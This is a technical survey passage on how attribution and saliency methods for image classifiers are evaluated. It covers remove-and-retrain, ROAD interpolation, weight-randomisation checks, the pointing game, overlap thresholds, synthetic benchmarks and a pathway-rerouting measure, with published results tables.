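Hooker, Erhan and colleagues introduced an older approach, remove and retrain (ROAR), in 2019. The researcher computes an attribution map for every training and test picture, replaces the highest-ranked pixels, trains a new network on the altered training pictures, and measures its accuracy on the altered test pictures. A large fall in accuracy is evidence for the ranking. Because the new network was trained on pictures containing the replacement, unfamiliarity with it is unlikely to explain the fall.

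Each method needs a new network for every share of pixels removed, so testing ten methods at five shares takes 50 networks. According to the summary of the results in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026), several attribution methods did about as well as random rankings.

A poor ROAR score doesn't show that a method was wrong about the original network. Suppose a classifier recognises dogs only by their faces, although their tails would also be enough to identify them. A correct ranking puts the face first. If the researcher removes every face and retrains, the new network can learn to use tails and stay accurate, so the correct ranking gets a poor score. ROAR measures how much information about the class is left in the pictures after removal, which can include information the original classifier didn't use.

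The shape of the removed area can also reveal the class. If a method outlines objects precisely, the gap in a picture of a giraffe is giraffe-shaped, and the new network can learn to recognise that shape. A more precise map could then get a worse score.

F-Fidelity, from 2025, avoids this by fine-tuning the classifier on pictures with randomly chosen parts removed. Because the parts are random, the gaps contain no clue to the class, and every attribution method is tested on the same network. But the fine-tuned network, like a retrained one, may use different evidence than the original classifier does.

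### Filling gaps from neighbouring pixels

ROAD, short for remove and debias, leaves the classifier unchanged. Rong, Leemann and colleagues introduced it in 2022 to deal with gaps whose shape reveals the class, a problem that also affects ordinary deletion. ROAD replaces each hidden pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours and adds a little noise. Some neighbours may be hidden too, so it solves for all the missing values together. For example, if a row of four pixels has visible values of 0.2 and 0.8 at its ends, the two hidden pixels between them become 0.4 and 0.6 before the noise is added. The gap has no hard edge, so its outline is harder to recognise.

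ROAD was also meant to make the two directions of removal give the same best method more often. In Schinagl and colleagues' tests on ViT-B/16, removing the least important pixels first and removing the most important first produced the same ranking: AHA, TIS, Metric-Driven Attributions, then ViT-CX. But AHA led TIS by only 0.003 when the least important pixels were removed first, and four methods are too few to show that such agreement is typical.

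The same experiment shows that which method scores higher can depend on what replaces the removed pixels. With blur adjusted to each picture, Metric-Driven Attributions had a higher insertion score than TIS, 0.856 against 0.761. On the same 5,000 pictures, TIS scored higher under ROAD, 0.712 against 0.687, when the least important pixels were removed first. The blur and ROAD scores aren't directly comparable in size, but the order of the two methods reversed.

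Trędowicz and colleagues compared ten methods on ViT-B/16, using the same maps and images for each test. The table shows seven of them, with their ranks among all ten in brackets. DAVE and LeGrad are gradient methods designed for transformers. Scores are average class probabilities in per cent. Higher is better in the first two columns, and lower is better in the last.

| Method | Least important first, mean colour | Least important first, ROAD | Most important first, ROAD |
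|---|---|---|---|
| SEAMS | 68.1 (1st) | 80.2 (2nd) | 39.7 (4th) |
| DAVE | 61.9 (2nd) | 76.7 (4th) | 64.7 (9th) |
| iGOS++ | 59.3 (3rd) | 76.2 (6th) | 27.4 (3rd) |
| LeGrad | 56.4 (4th) | 71.3 (8th) | 23.2 (joint 1st) |
| Extremal perturbations | 55.7 (joint 5th) | 70.4 (9th) | 44.4 (5th) |
| Integrated Gradients | 54.0 (8th) | 83.1 (1st) | 51.2 (6th) |
| Gradient times pixel value | 41.7 (9th) | 79.6 (3rd) | 55.1 (8th) |

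The first two columns use the same direction of removal, so the change in ranking comes almost entirely from how the removed pixels are replaced, though the ROAD curves also start at 10% removed instead of zero. Integrated Gradients moves from eighth place to first. The rank correlation between the two columns is only 0.19 across all ten methods. The correlation between ROAD's two directions is −0.28, so ROAD doesn't make the two directions agree here.

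The two removal directions disagree partly because some maps give negative values to pixels that count against the class, which puts those pixels last in the ranking. Removing the lowest-ranked pixels first can then raise the target score, which helps such a map in that direction but not in the other.

The score also depends on the spacing of the visible pixels, because ROAD can fill the gaps between scattered pixels much better than the area around a single block. Trędowicz and colleagues tested this with two control masks made without using the classifier, which differed only in the layout of the visible pixels. With 10% of the pixels visible, ConvNeXt-Tiny gave the correct class an average probability of 43.9% when they were scattered at random and 17.4% when they formed a box in the centre.

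Integrated Gradients' 47% on this network is hardly better than the random scatter's score. On a small vision transformer, Integrated Gradients scored 28.3%, far below the scatter's 51.6%. With 20% of the pixels visible, it did better than the scatter on both networks. A method with compact maps can therefore look worse under ROAD than one with scattered maps, even if it picks more important regions. Comparing each method with a control of similar layout would show how much of the score comes from the choice of pixels.

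### A test on breast scans

Poolpol and colleagues examined the choice of replacement outside ImageNet, using a vision transformer that classifies three-dimensional MRI scans of single breasts as no lesion, benign or malignant. One part of the network processes each slice of the scan, and another combines the slices. The dataset had 1,022 scans, and the classifier was right on 57% of the 116 used for testing.

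They removed patches in four ways. Three replaced the patch with black, white or the darkest value in the scan. The black and white were extreme values that no test scan contained. The fourth, attention masking, stops the transformer from using the patch at all, which isn't possible with a convolutional network.

The table gives deletion scores, where lower is better. Gradient Attention Rollout follows attention through the transformer's layers and weights it by the gradient of the class score. HiResCAM is a version of Grad-CAM that uses a separate gradient for each position instead of an average.

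| Ranking | Black | White | Darkest value | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

When removed patches are replaced with black, the random ranking does about as well as the attribution methods and slightly better than HiResCAM. The black patches themselves lower the classifier's confidence so much that it hardly matters which patches are removed first. Attention masking separates the methods from the random ranking much more clearly.

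Poolpol and colleagues' figures support a weaker claim than their conclusion that the order of methods depends strongly on the replacement. Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout are the best two methods in every column. They swap places over differences of at most 0.010, and their 95% intervals overlap in each case. The study averages the interval bounds of the three classes, which makes the intervals about 1.7 times too wide if the classes are equally uncertain, but the intervals would still overlap if this were corrected.

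The order lower down is unclear because the paper reports two different scores for GMAR, another attention-based method, under attention masking. One table gives 0.412, which places GMAR ahead of HiResCAM, but another gives about 0.445, which places it behind.

The study also found that a comparison can be unfair even with a good replacement, because some attribution methods explain one class while others give the same map for every class. When the team averaged Grad-CAM's maps over the three classes and ignored the signs of the gradients, Grad-CAM's deletion score with attention masking worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, close to the random ranking's score. A method's lead over one that ignores the class may therefore come from being given the class to explain.

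### A procedure for comparing two methods

The following procedure tests whether one method still outperforms another when pixels are removed in a different way. The maps, pictures, classifier and target score stay the same.

1. **Choose at least three replacements with different faults.** Mean colour, blur and ROAD's interpolation would be a reasonable set. If a method used one of them during its search or training, the other two are the more informative tests.
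2. **Run both directions with each replacement.** With insertion and deletion, three replacements give six tests. Report each result separately, because averages can hide a reversal. On ViT-B/16, AHA and Metric-Driven Attributions tie on average insertion score, but Metric-Driven Attributions leads with black and mean colour, and AHA leads with blur.
3. **Include rankings that ignore the classifier.** One should be random and another should start at the centre and move outwards, since photographers often put the object there. For smooth maps, a map borrowed from a different picture is a useful third control because it has a similar layout. If these controls score as well as the real methods, that test can't support a claim about either method.
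4. **Calculate intervals for the difference between the methods.** Subtract one method's score from the other's for each picture, then resample the pictures thousands of times to see how much the average difference varies. If the study compares many methods, correct for the number of comparisons.
5. **Claim that one method is better only if it leads in every test and the intervals exclude zero.** Otherwise, limit the claim to the direction or replacements for which the lead holds.

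The fourth step uses differences because some pictures are hard for every method, which makes the separate scores vary more than the gap between them. On the retinal pictures in its tests, SEAMS scored 65.9 (95% interval 62.7 to 69.1). AttnLRP, which passes relevance backwards through the network, scored 62.2 (58.8 to 65.7). The intervals overlap, but the difference was significant in a test on the paired scores.

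We can partly test the procedure on a convolutional network using the published results for ConvNeXt Small. Schinagl and colleagues report separate scores for three replacements on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The table compares Grad-CAM with AHA after three refinement steps.

| Replacement | Deletion: AHA | Deletion: Grad-CAM | Insertion: AHA | Insertion: Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
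| Black | 0.122 | 0.237 | 0.568 | 0.595 |
| Mean colour | 0.174 | 0.308 | 0.624 | 0.661 |
| Blur | 0.177 | 0.279 | 0.632 | 0.624 |

Refined AHA has a better deletion score than Grad-CAM with all three replacements, by at least 0.10. For insertion, Grad-CAM scores better with black and mean colour but AHA scores better with blur, so the results don't show that either method is better overall. The evidence that refined AHA is better at deletion is limited to these three replacements, and it is provisional because the comparison has no random or centred control and no intervals for the differences.

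## Testing attributions against changed weights, known answers and internal activity

Insertion and deletion tests score a map using only the classifier's output on altered versions of a picture. Other tests check how the map changes when the network is changed, whether it agrees with object labels, whether it highlights parts of the picture already known to matter, and what happens in the network's hidden layers.

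### Replacing learned weights with random ones

A map that explains a trained network should change when the network's learned weights are replaced with random ones. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They randomised the weights from the top layer down, recomputing the map after each layer, until no learned weights were left. In a second version, they randomised a single layer each time and left the others intact. They compared the maps using rank correlation and two measures of visual similarity.

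Randomizing the weights changed the maps from the plain gradient and from Grad-CAM, but those from guided backpropagation stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. The guided backpropagation maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use a network. With Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized. The maps stayed similar to the originals when the comparison ignored the signs of the values, but the rank correlation fell to zero almost immediately when the signs were included.

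Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels until each had memorised more than 95% of its training set. These networks had learned nothing general about the classes, yet guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as evidence for the class.

Neither experiment included a mask optimiser. Fong and colleagues ran the layer-by-layer test on extremal perturbations for VGG16, using the hybrid objective, and the masks clearly changed, but they showed this only in pictures. Møller and colleagues measured how similar the maps were before and after randomisation, for both extremal perturbations and Ra-NEM, their trained ranking network. The table gives the average rank correlation over 100 images.

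| Classifier | Ra-NEM | Extremal perturbations, 10% area | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.091 | 0.032 | 0.240 |
| ConvNeXt Small | −0.096 | 0.275 | −0.002 |
| VGG16 | 0.182 | 0.033 | −0.485 |
| Vision transformer | 0.029 | 0.213 | Not reported |
| Average | 0.051 | 0.138 | −0.082 |

Møller and colleagues treat an average close to zero as a pass, but averaging lets positive and negative correlations cancel. Grad-CAM++ seems to pass with an average of −0.082, but its correlation on VGG16 is −0.485, so the new map is still related to the old one, partly as a reversed copy. Cancellation affects Ra-NEM's average less because none of its four correlations is far from zero.

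For extremal perturbations, the correlation can be converted into an overlap. If two binary masks each keep 10% of the picture and have a correlation of $r$, they share a fraction $0.1 + 0.9r$ of their area. The masks from before and after the weights changed share about 13% of their area on ResNet50, barely above the 10% expected by chance, and about 35% on ConvNeXt. Something other than the learned weights, perhaps the preference for smooth and compact shapes, may be helping to place the ConvNeXt masks.

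Passing this test shows that a method depends on the weights, but not that its rankings are right. A method that passes would still pass if all its rankings were reversed, with the least important region first, because the correlation between two reversed maps is the same as between the originals. A failure is more informative, because a map that looks the same for a trained and a random network can't show what the network learned. But some similarity can come from the image itself. For example, Integrated Gradients with a black reference gives black pixels a value of zero whatever the weights are.

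### Pointing at the labelled object

The pointing game tests whether a map peaks on an object that people have labelled. The researcher computes a map for each class present in a picture and counts a hit if the map's highest point falls inside an object of that class. The score is the share of maps that hit.

A binary mask has no single highest point, so Fong and colleagues add up four masks of different areas, which gives each pixel a value from 0 to 4. Many pixels usually tie for the top value, so the researchers then blur the total with a standard deviation of 9% of the picture's shorter side. This puts the peak near the middle of the densest cluster, though it may fall outside all the masks. For example, if the shorter side is 224 pixels, two small spots of equal strength less than about 40 pixels apart merge into one peak halfway between them.

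The next table gives the 2019 hit percentages on the PASCAL VOC and COCO photographs. Numbers in brackets are for a subset of difficult pictures. COCO has smaller objects, so its masks preserved 1.8% to 10% of the picture, compared with 2.5% to 20% for VOC.

| Pictures and network | Centre of the picture | Plain gradient | RISE | Grad-CAM | Extremal perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, VGG16 | 69.6 (42.4) | 76.3 (56.9) | 86.9 (75.1) | 86.6 (74.0) | 88.0 (76.1) |
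| VOC, ResNet50 | 69.6 (42.4) | 72.3 (56.8) | 86.4 (78.8) | 90.4 (82.3) | 88.9 (78.7) |
| COCO, VGG16 | 27.8 (19.5) | 37.7 (31.4) | 50.8 (45.3) | 54.2 (49.0) | 51.5 (45.9) |
| COCO, ResNet50 | 27.8 (19.5) | 35.0 (29.4) | 54.7 (50.0) | 57.3 (52.3) | 56.5 (51.5) |

Extremal perturbations beat Grad-CAM only on VOC with VGG16. Always choosing the centre of the image scores 69.6% on VOC, so the difficult subset and COCO are better tests of whether a map locates the object.

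A faithful map should fail this test if the classifier relies on the background. If a network recognises trains by their tracks, a faithful map peaks on the tracks, outside the train, and scores a miss. A map that outlined trains would score a hit every time but misrepresent the network. The COVID-19 classifier that responded to printed characters on chest X-rays is a real case. If people had labelled the lungs as the object, Grad-CAM would probably have scored better than iGOS++, although only iGOS++ found the characters.

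A hit therefore shows agreement with people, and is evidence of faithfulness only if the classifier is known to rely on the object. A miss can mean that the map is wrong or that the classifier uses something else. To distinguish these cases, a researcher can hide the area around the peak, then hide the labelled object instead, and compare how far the target score falls each time.

### How the threshold changes an overlap score

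Overlap tests compare the whole highlighted region with the labelled object, which requires a threshold to turn the map into a region. The score, intersection over union, is the area the two regions share divided by the area they cover together. To examine how much the threshold matters, Aksoy (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, rescaled the maps of seven methods to run from 0 to 1 and scored them at 19 thresholds. The test used 500 skin images with outlined lesions and a ResNet-18 trained to detect melanoma. The table shows four of the methods. XRAI adds up Integrated Gradients over image regions, and the SmoothGrad version averages Integrated Gradients over noisy copies of the picture.

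| Method | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.7 | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.278 | 0.233 | 0.148 | 0.184 |
| SmoothGrad Integrated Gradients | 0.198 | 0.110 | 0.054 | 0.117 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.186 | 0.127 | 0.067 | 0.115 |
| LIME | 0.157 | 0.157 | 0.157 | 0.141 |

LIME ranks fourth of the seven methods at a threshold of 0.3 and first at 0.7, although its score is the same at every threshold. Its maps probably marked each superpixel as either in or out, so every threshold produced the same region. A binary extremal mask would behave the same way, but the study didn't include any mask optimisers. The score of such a mask depends more on the area it preserves than on the threshold. If it preserves 10% of the picture and the object covers 40%, the score can't exceed 0.25, even if the mask lies entirely on the object.

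Aksoy recommends using the area under the curve across all thresholds, which avoids choosing one threshold arbitrarily. However, the area still depends on how a map's values are spread. For example, squaring every value leaves the ranking unchanged but turns 0.7 into 0.49, which moves pixels across thresholds and changes the area.

The paper's percentages also need careful reading. The thresholds run from 0.05 to 0.95, a range of 0.9, so a map with constant overlap gets an area 10% below that overlap. This explains the 10% difference that the paper reports for LIME at every threshold. The swing of more than 200 percentage points reported for Integrated Gradients is also relative to its area, while the overlap itself fell from 0.090 to 0.020.

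Another solution is to select the same top percentage of pixels from each map. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) does this in steps from the top 10% to the top 90% when testing how hiding pixels affects the classifier. In an overlap test, the same rule would compare methods at equal area, using only how they rank the pixels.

### Pictures and networks with a known answer

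Object labels show where an object is, but not what the network uses. Researchers can instead build an image or network for which they know at least part of the correct attribution.

*Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022) uses a Grid Pointing Game, in which an ordinary classifier sees a grid of photographs from different classes, and the map for one class should mark the cell that contains it. A perfect score is 1, and a random map scores 0.25. The correct cell is not completely certain, because the classifier can still use the other cells. For example, water in a neighbouring photograph might raise the score for "duck".

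The DiFull test removes this uncertainty by changing the network so that each part that produces a class score is connected to only one cell. Pixels in the other cells can't affect that score. In a third test, DiPart, the filters near a cell's border can also respond to some pixels in the next cell.

Methods that pass signals backwards through the network score almost perfectly on DiFull, because the gradient with respect to a disconnected cell is exactly zero. The same reasoning applies to guided backpropagation, even though that method fails the weight test. Passing DiFull therefore shows that a method ignores pixels that can't affect the score, but not that it ranks the other pixels correctly. Failing is serious, because it means the method credits pixels that have no effect on the score.

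The original tests used VGG11 and ResNet18. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) extended them to seven networks and added methods that hide parts of the image. Extremal masks are difficult to test this way because their area is fixed. A mask that must preserve 40% of a four-cell grid has to include at least 15% of the grid from disconnected cells, so at most 62.5% of the mask can be in the connected cell. The test is fair to mask methods only if the mask covers less than 25% of the grid.

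Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) built *FunnyBirds*, a dataset of artificial birds with removable parts. It has 50,000 training pictures and 500 test pictures. Each bird has a beak, eyes, feet, wings and a tail, and each of the 50 classes has its own combination of these parts. A computer program draws the birds, so it can leave out a beak without making a hole in the picture. The training pictures also include birds with missing parts, so that incomplete birds are familiar to the network. For these pictures, every class that fits the remaining parts counts as correct.

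One of the tests removes a single part at a time and records how far the target logit falls. A good explanation should rank the parts in the same order as these drops. In the four-region example, hiding one region lowers the score by 0.45 for B, 0.40 for C and 0.15 for A, and raises it by 0.05 for D. The correct order for this test is therefore B, C, A, D, and the ranking A, B, C, D has a rank correlation of only 0.4 with it.

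Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that this test treats the parts as if they worked separately, which may not be true of the real network. Parts could often be redundant in their dataset, which uses only 50 of the 2,592 possible combinations of four beaks, three eyes, four feet, nine tails and six wings. A bird without its beak could be mistaken for another class only if that class had the same eyes, feet, wings and tail. If the classes were chosen at random, this would happen for about 6% of them, or about 14% if the missing part were the tail. A network could therefore often recognise a bird just as well with any one part removed, and the test would then record little importance for all five.

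A second test handles redundancy better. It compares the parts marked by the explanation with the best-matching set of parts that is enough to identify the class. The benchmark also checks the network itself by removing background objects and counting how many removals lower the target logit by less than 5%. This removes the ambiguity in the pointing game, because if the network ignores the background, a map that marks it is wrong.

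The benchmark's suggested score for each part of these birds is the sum of a map's values inside that part. With a binary mask, this sum counts visible pixels, so a fully visible wing scores higher than a fully visible eye because it is larger. Ranking the parts by the smallest mask in which they appear would avoid this.

The same research group later applied single deletion to ImageNet classifiers. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) trains the classifiers to tolerate the deletions, so that images with missing parts are not unusual inputs, and ranks 23 attribution methods. It reports that Integrated Gradients can do better than class-activation methods and methods that hide parts of the image.

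This test and the insertion test measure different things, although their results seem to conflict. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (Zhang and McMillan, 2025) reports that on VGG16, Integrated Gradients had the lowest insertion score of all the methods compared, 0.098, but also the best deletion score, 0.039. Single deletion resembles the first steps of the deletion test, whereas a preservation mask is meant to identify a set of regions that is enough on its own to support the classification. The benchmark also showed that the sign of the values matters more than researchers had assumed, which puts masks at a disadvantage because they can't mark a region as evidence against the class.

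A good single-deletion score means that a map correctly ranks the parts by the effect of removing each one alone. A map may score poorly because it is wrong or because it was designed to find sets of regions. A network trained to tolerate deletions, such as one fine-tuned for F-Fidelity, may use different evidence from an ordinary network.

### The same score through different channels

A masked picture may get a high target score because it activates features that played little part in the network's response to the whole picture. Zhang and McMillan call this pathway rerouting. To provoke it, they wrote Ensemble Quantile Optimization (EQO), which directly optimises the insertion curve for one picture. EQO looks for masks that raise the target logit while preserving 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the picture, each containing the one before. It averages the five masks to produce the attribution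 map.

They measure rerouting in three steps:

1. Show the network the whole picture and switch off the channel in its last feature block whose loss lowers the class probability most. Repeat with the remaining channels until the probability has halved.
2. Run the insertion test with all channels on, and again with the selected channels off.
3. Divide the second score by the first:

$$\rho = \frac{\mathrm{Ins}_{\text{channels off}}}{\mathrm{Ins}_{\text{channels on}}}$$

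By design, the whole picture at the end of the insertion curve keeps at most half its probability. A value of $\rho$ well above 0.5 therefore means that the probabilities for the partly hidden pictures depended less on these channels than the probability for the whole picture did.

The table gives results for 3,000 ImageNet pictures per network. The two ClipGrad rows show EQO with the proposed remedy.

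| Method | VGG16: insertion | Deletion | $\rho$ | ResNet50: insertion | Deletion | $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EQO | 0.729 | 0.185 | 0.793 | 0.849 | 0.207 | 0.822 |
| EQO with ClipGrad, strict | 0.512 | 0.117 | 0.360 | 0.590 | 0.121 | 0.422 |
| EQO with ClipGrad, relaxed | 0.566 | 0.081 | 0.423 | 0.626 | 0.093 | 0.458 |
| Extremal perturbations | 0.473 | 0.130 | 0.368 | 0.516 | 0.149 | 0.408 |
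| RISE | 0.431 | 0.103 | 0.357 | 0.480 | 0.125 | 0.382 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.453 | 0.102 | 0.388 | 0.563 | 0.139 | 0.433 |

EQO has by far the best insertion scores, but about 80% of each score remains when the selected channels are switched off. Switching off the same number of random channels in VGG16 had almost no effect on any method's score. EQO also clearly differed from the other methods when Zhang and McMillan repeated the measurement at three layers with three stopping points.

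Extremal perturbations have about the same $\rho$ as Grad-CAM and RISE, so optimising a mask doesn't always cause rerouting. Their masks are smooth, while EQO's loss contains only the target logit and an area penalty, with no term for smoothness. The main comparison doesn't include a smoothed version of EQO, so it can't show whether EQO's rerouting comes from optimising the insertion curve directly or from allowing fine patterns in the mask.

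A second test also suggests that EQO draws such patterns. Zhang and McMillan ran it on a completely black image, targeting each of the other 999 classes in turn. It produced the target class for 94.7% of them on VGG16 and 97.1% on ResNet50. Because masking replaced pixels with the mean colour, the mask could draw in black and grey, and the network classified the drawing as the target. Fong and Vedaldi tried to prevent this adversarial behaviour by using coarse, smooth masks.

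The usual output measures might not have revealed the problem. EQO has the highest insertion minus deletion score of any method in the study, 0.544 on VGG16 and 0.642 on ResNet50. But its deletion scores are the worst in the table, so a researcher who required the top method to have the best scores on both insertion and deletion would not have ranked it first.

Zhang and McMillan also compared the activations in the last feature block with those for the whole picture. The average squared difference on VGG16 was 3.62 for EQO and 0.67 for extremal perturbations. They report that EQO's activations also had a lower cosine similarity to those for the whole picture than the comparison methods' did, but in their table Integrated Gradients scored 0.260 and EQO 0.344. Since Integrated Gradients also has a very low insertion score, a low similarity may just mean that the revealed pixels haven't yet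 restored the object.

The remedy, ClipGrad, changes the gradient during the search. If a unit has an activation of 2 for the whole picture and 3 for the masked one, the strict version blocks the part of the gradient that would raise the activation further, but allows changes that bring it back towards 2. The relaxed version stops increases only in units that were inactive for the whole picture. Neither version changes the network's weights.

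Both versions bring $\rho$ down to about the level of the other methods and still have better insertion scores than extremal perturbations. They also reduce the success rate on black pictures to about 0.1%. But a third version of ClipGrad, with a $\rho$ of 0.424 on VGG16, still produced 95.2% of the requested classes from a black picture, so a low $\rho$ alone doesn't rule out an adversarial mask.

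The results are less favourable on newer networks. On ConvNeXt-Tiny, strict ClipGrad lowered $\rho$ from 0.865 to 0.492, but its insertion score of 0.513 was below Grad-CAM's 0.588. For DeiT-Small, a vision transformer, the measure switches off image patches instead of channels. EQO's ratio was 0.453, slightly lower than AttnLRP's 0.467, so EQO no longer stood out on this measure.

### Whether a faithful ranking must preserve the internal route

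Zhang and McMillan argue that an attribution is faithful only if the selected pixels control the output through the computation that produced the original prediction. This requirement is reasonable if the attribution is meant to explain how the network classified the whole image. A black-and-grey pattern that activates unrelated channels doesn't explain that, even if it produces the right class.

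The requirement is too strict for a claim about sufficiency. In the four-region example, suppose one group of channels responds to B and C together and another responds to A. The first group might have the greater effect when the whole picture is shown, so the procedure would switch it off. A alone would still score 0.40, which would look like rerouting even though the network can use A as evidence for the class. This could happen with real photographs, because a picture often has several regions that are each sufficient for the network.

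A high $\rho$ can also arise when other channels add to the evidence from the original route instead of replacing it. Suppose the selected channels add 2.2 to the log-odds of the class for both the whole picture and a masked one. If the whole picture has log-odds of 2, switching those channels off lowers the class probability from 0.88 to 0.45. If other channels have raised the masked picture's log-odds to 6, switching off the selected channels lowers the probability only from 0.998 to 0.978. The ratio is close to 1, even though the selected channels contribute as much as before. Measuring the loss in log-odds as well as in probability would help tell these cases apart.

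Zhang and McMillan accept that $\rho$ can rank methods but can't certify them. Every masked picture changes the hidden activity to some extent, and no threshold separates an acceptable change from rerouting. The result also depends on the chosen layer and on setting channels to zero, which may itself create unnatural activity.

The most reasonable use of $\rho$ is as a warning for methods that optimise the insertion curve. Ra-NEM and AHA would be good methods to test, because each trains on quantities close to that curve. They may be less prone to rerouting than EQO, since one set of weights has to produce maps for many pictures, but the study did not include them. If either had a high $\rho$, a researcher could repeat the insertion test with another replacement and run the method on black pictures. A region that keeps its effect under other replacements may be an alternative source of real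 evidence. But if the method can make the classifier predict almost any class from a black picture, it is creating evidence that the picture does not contain.
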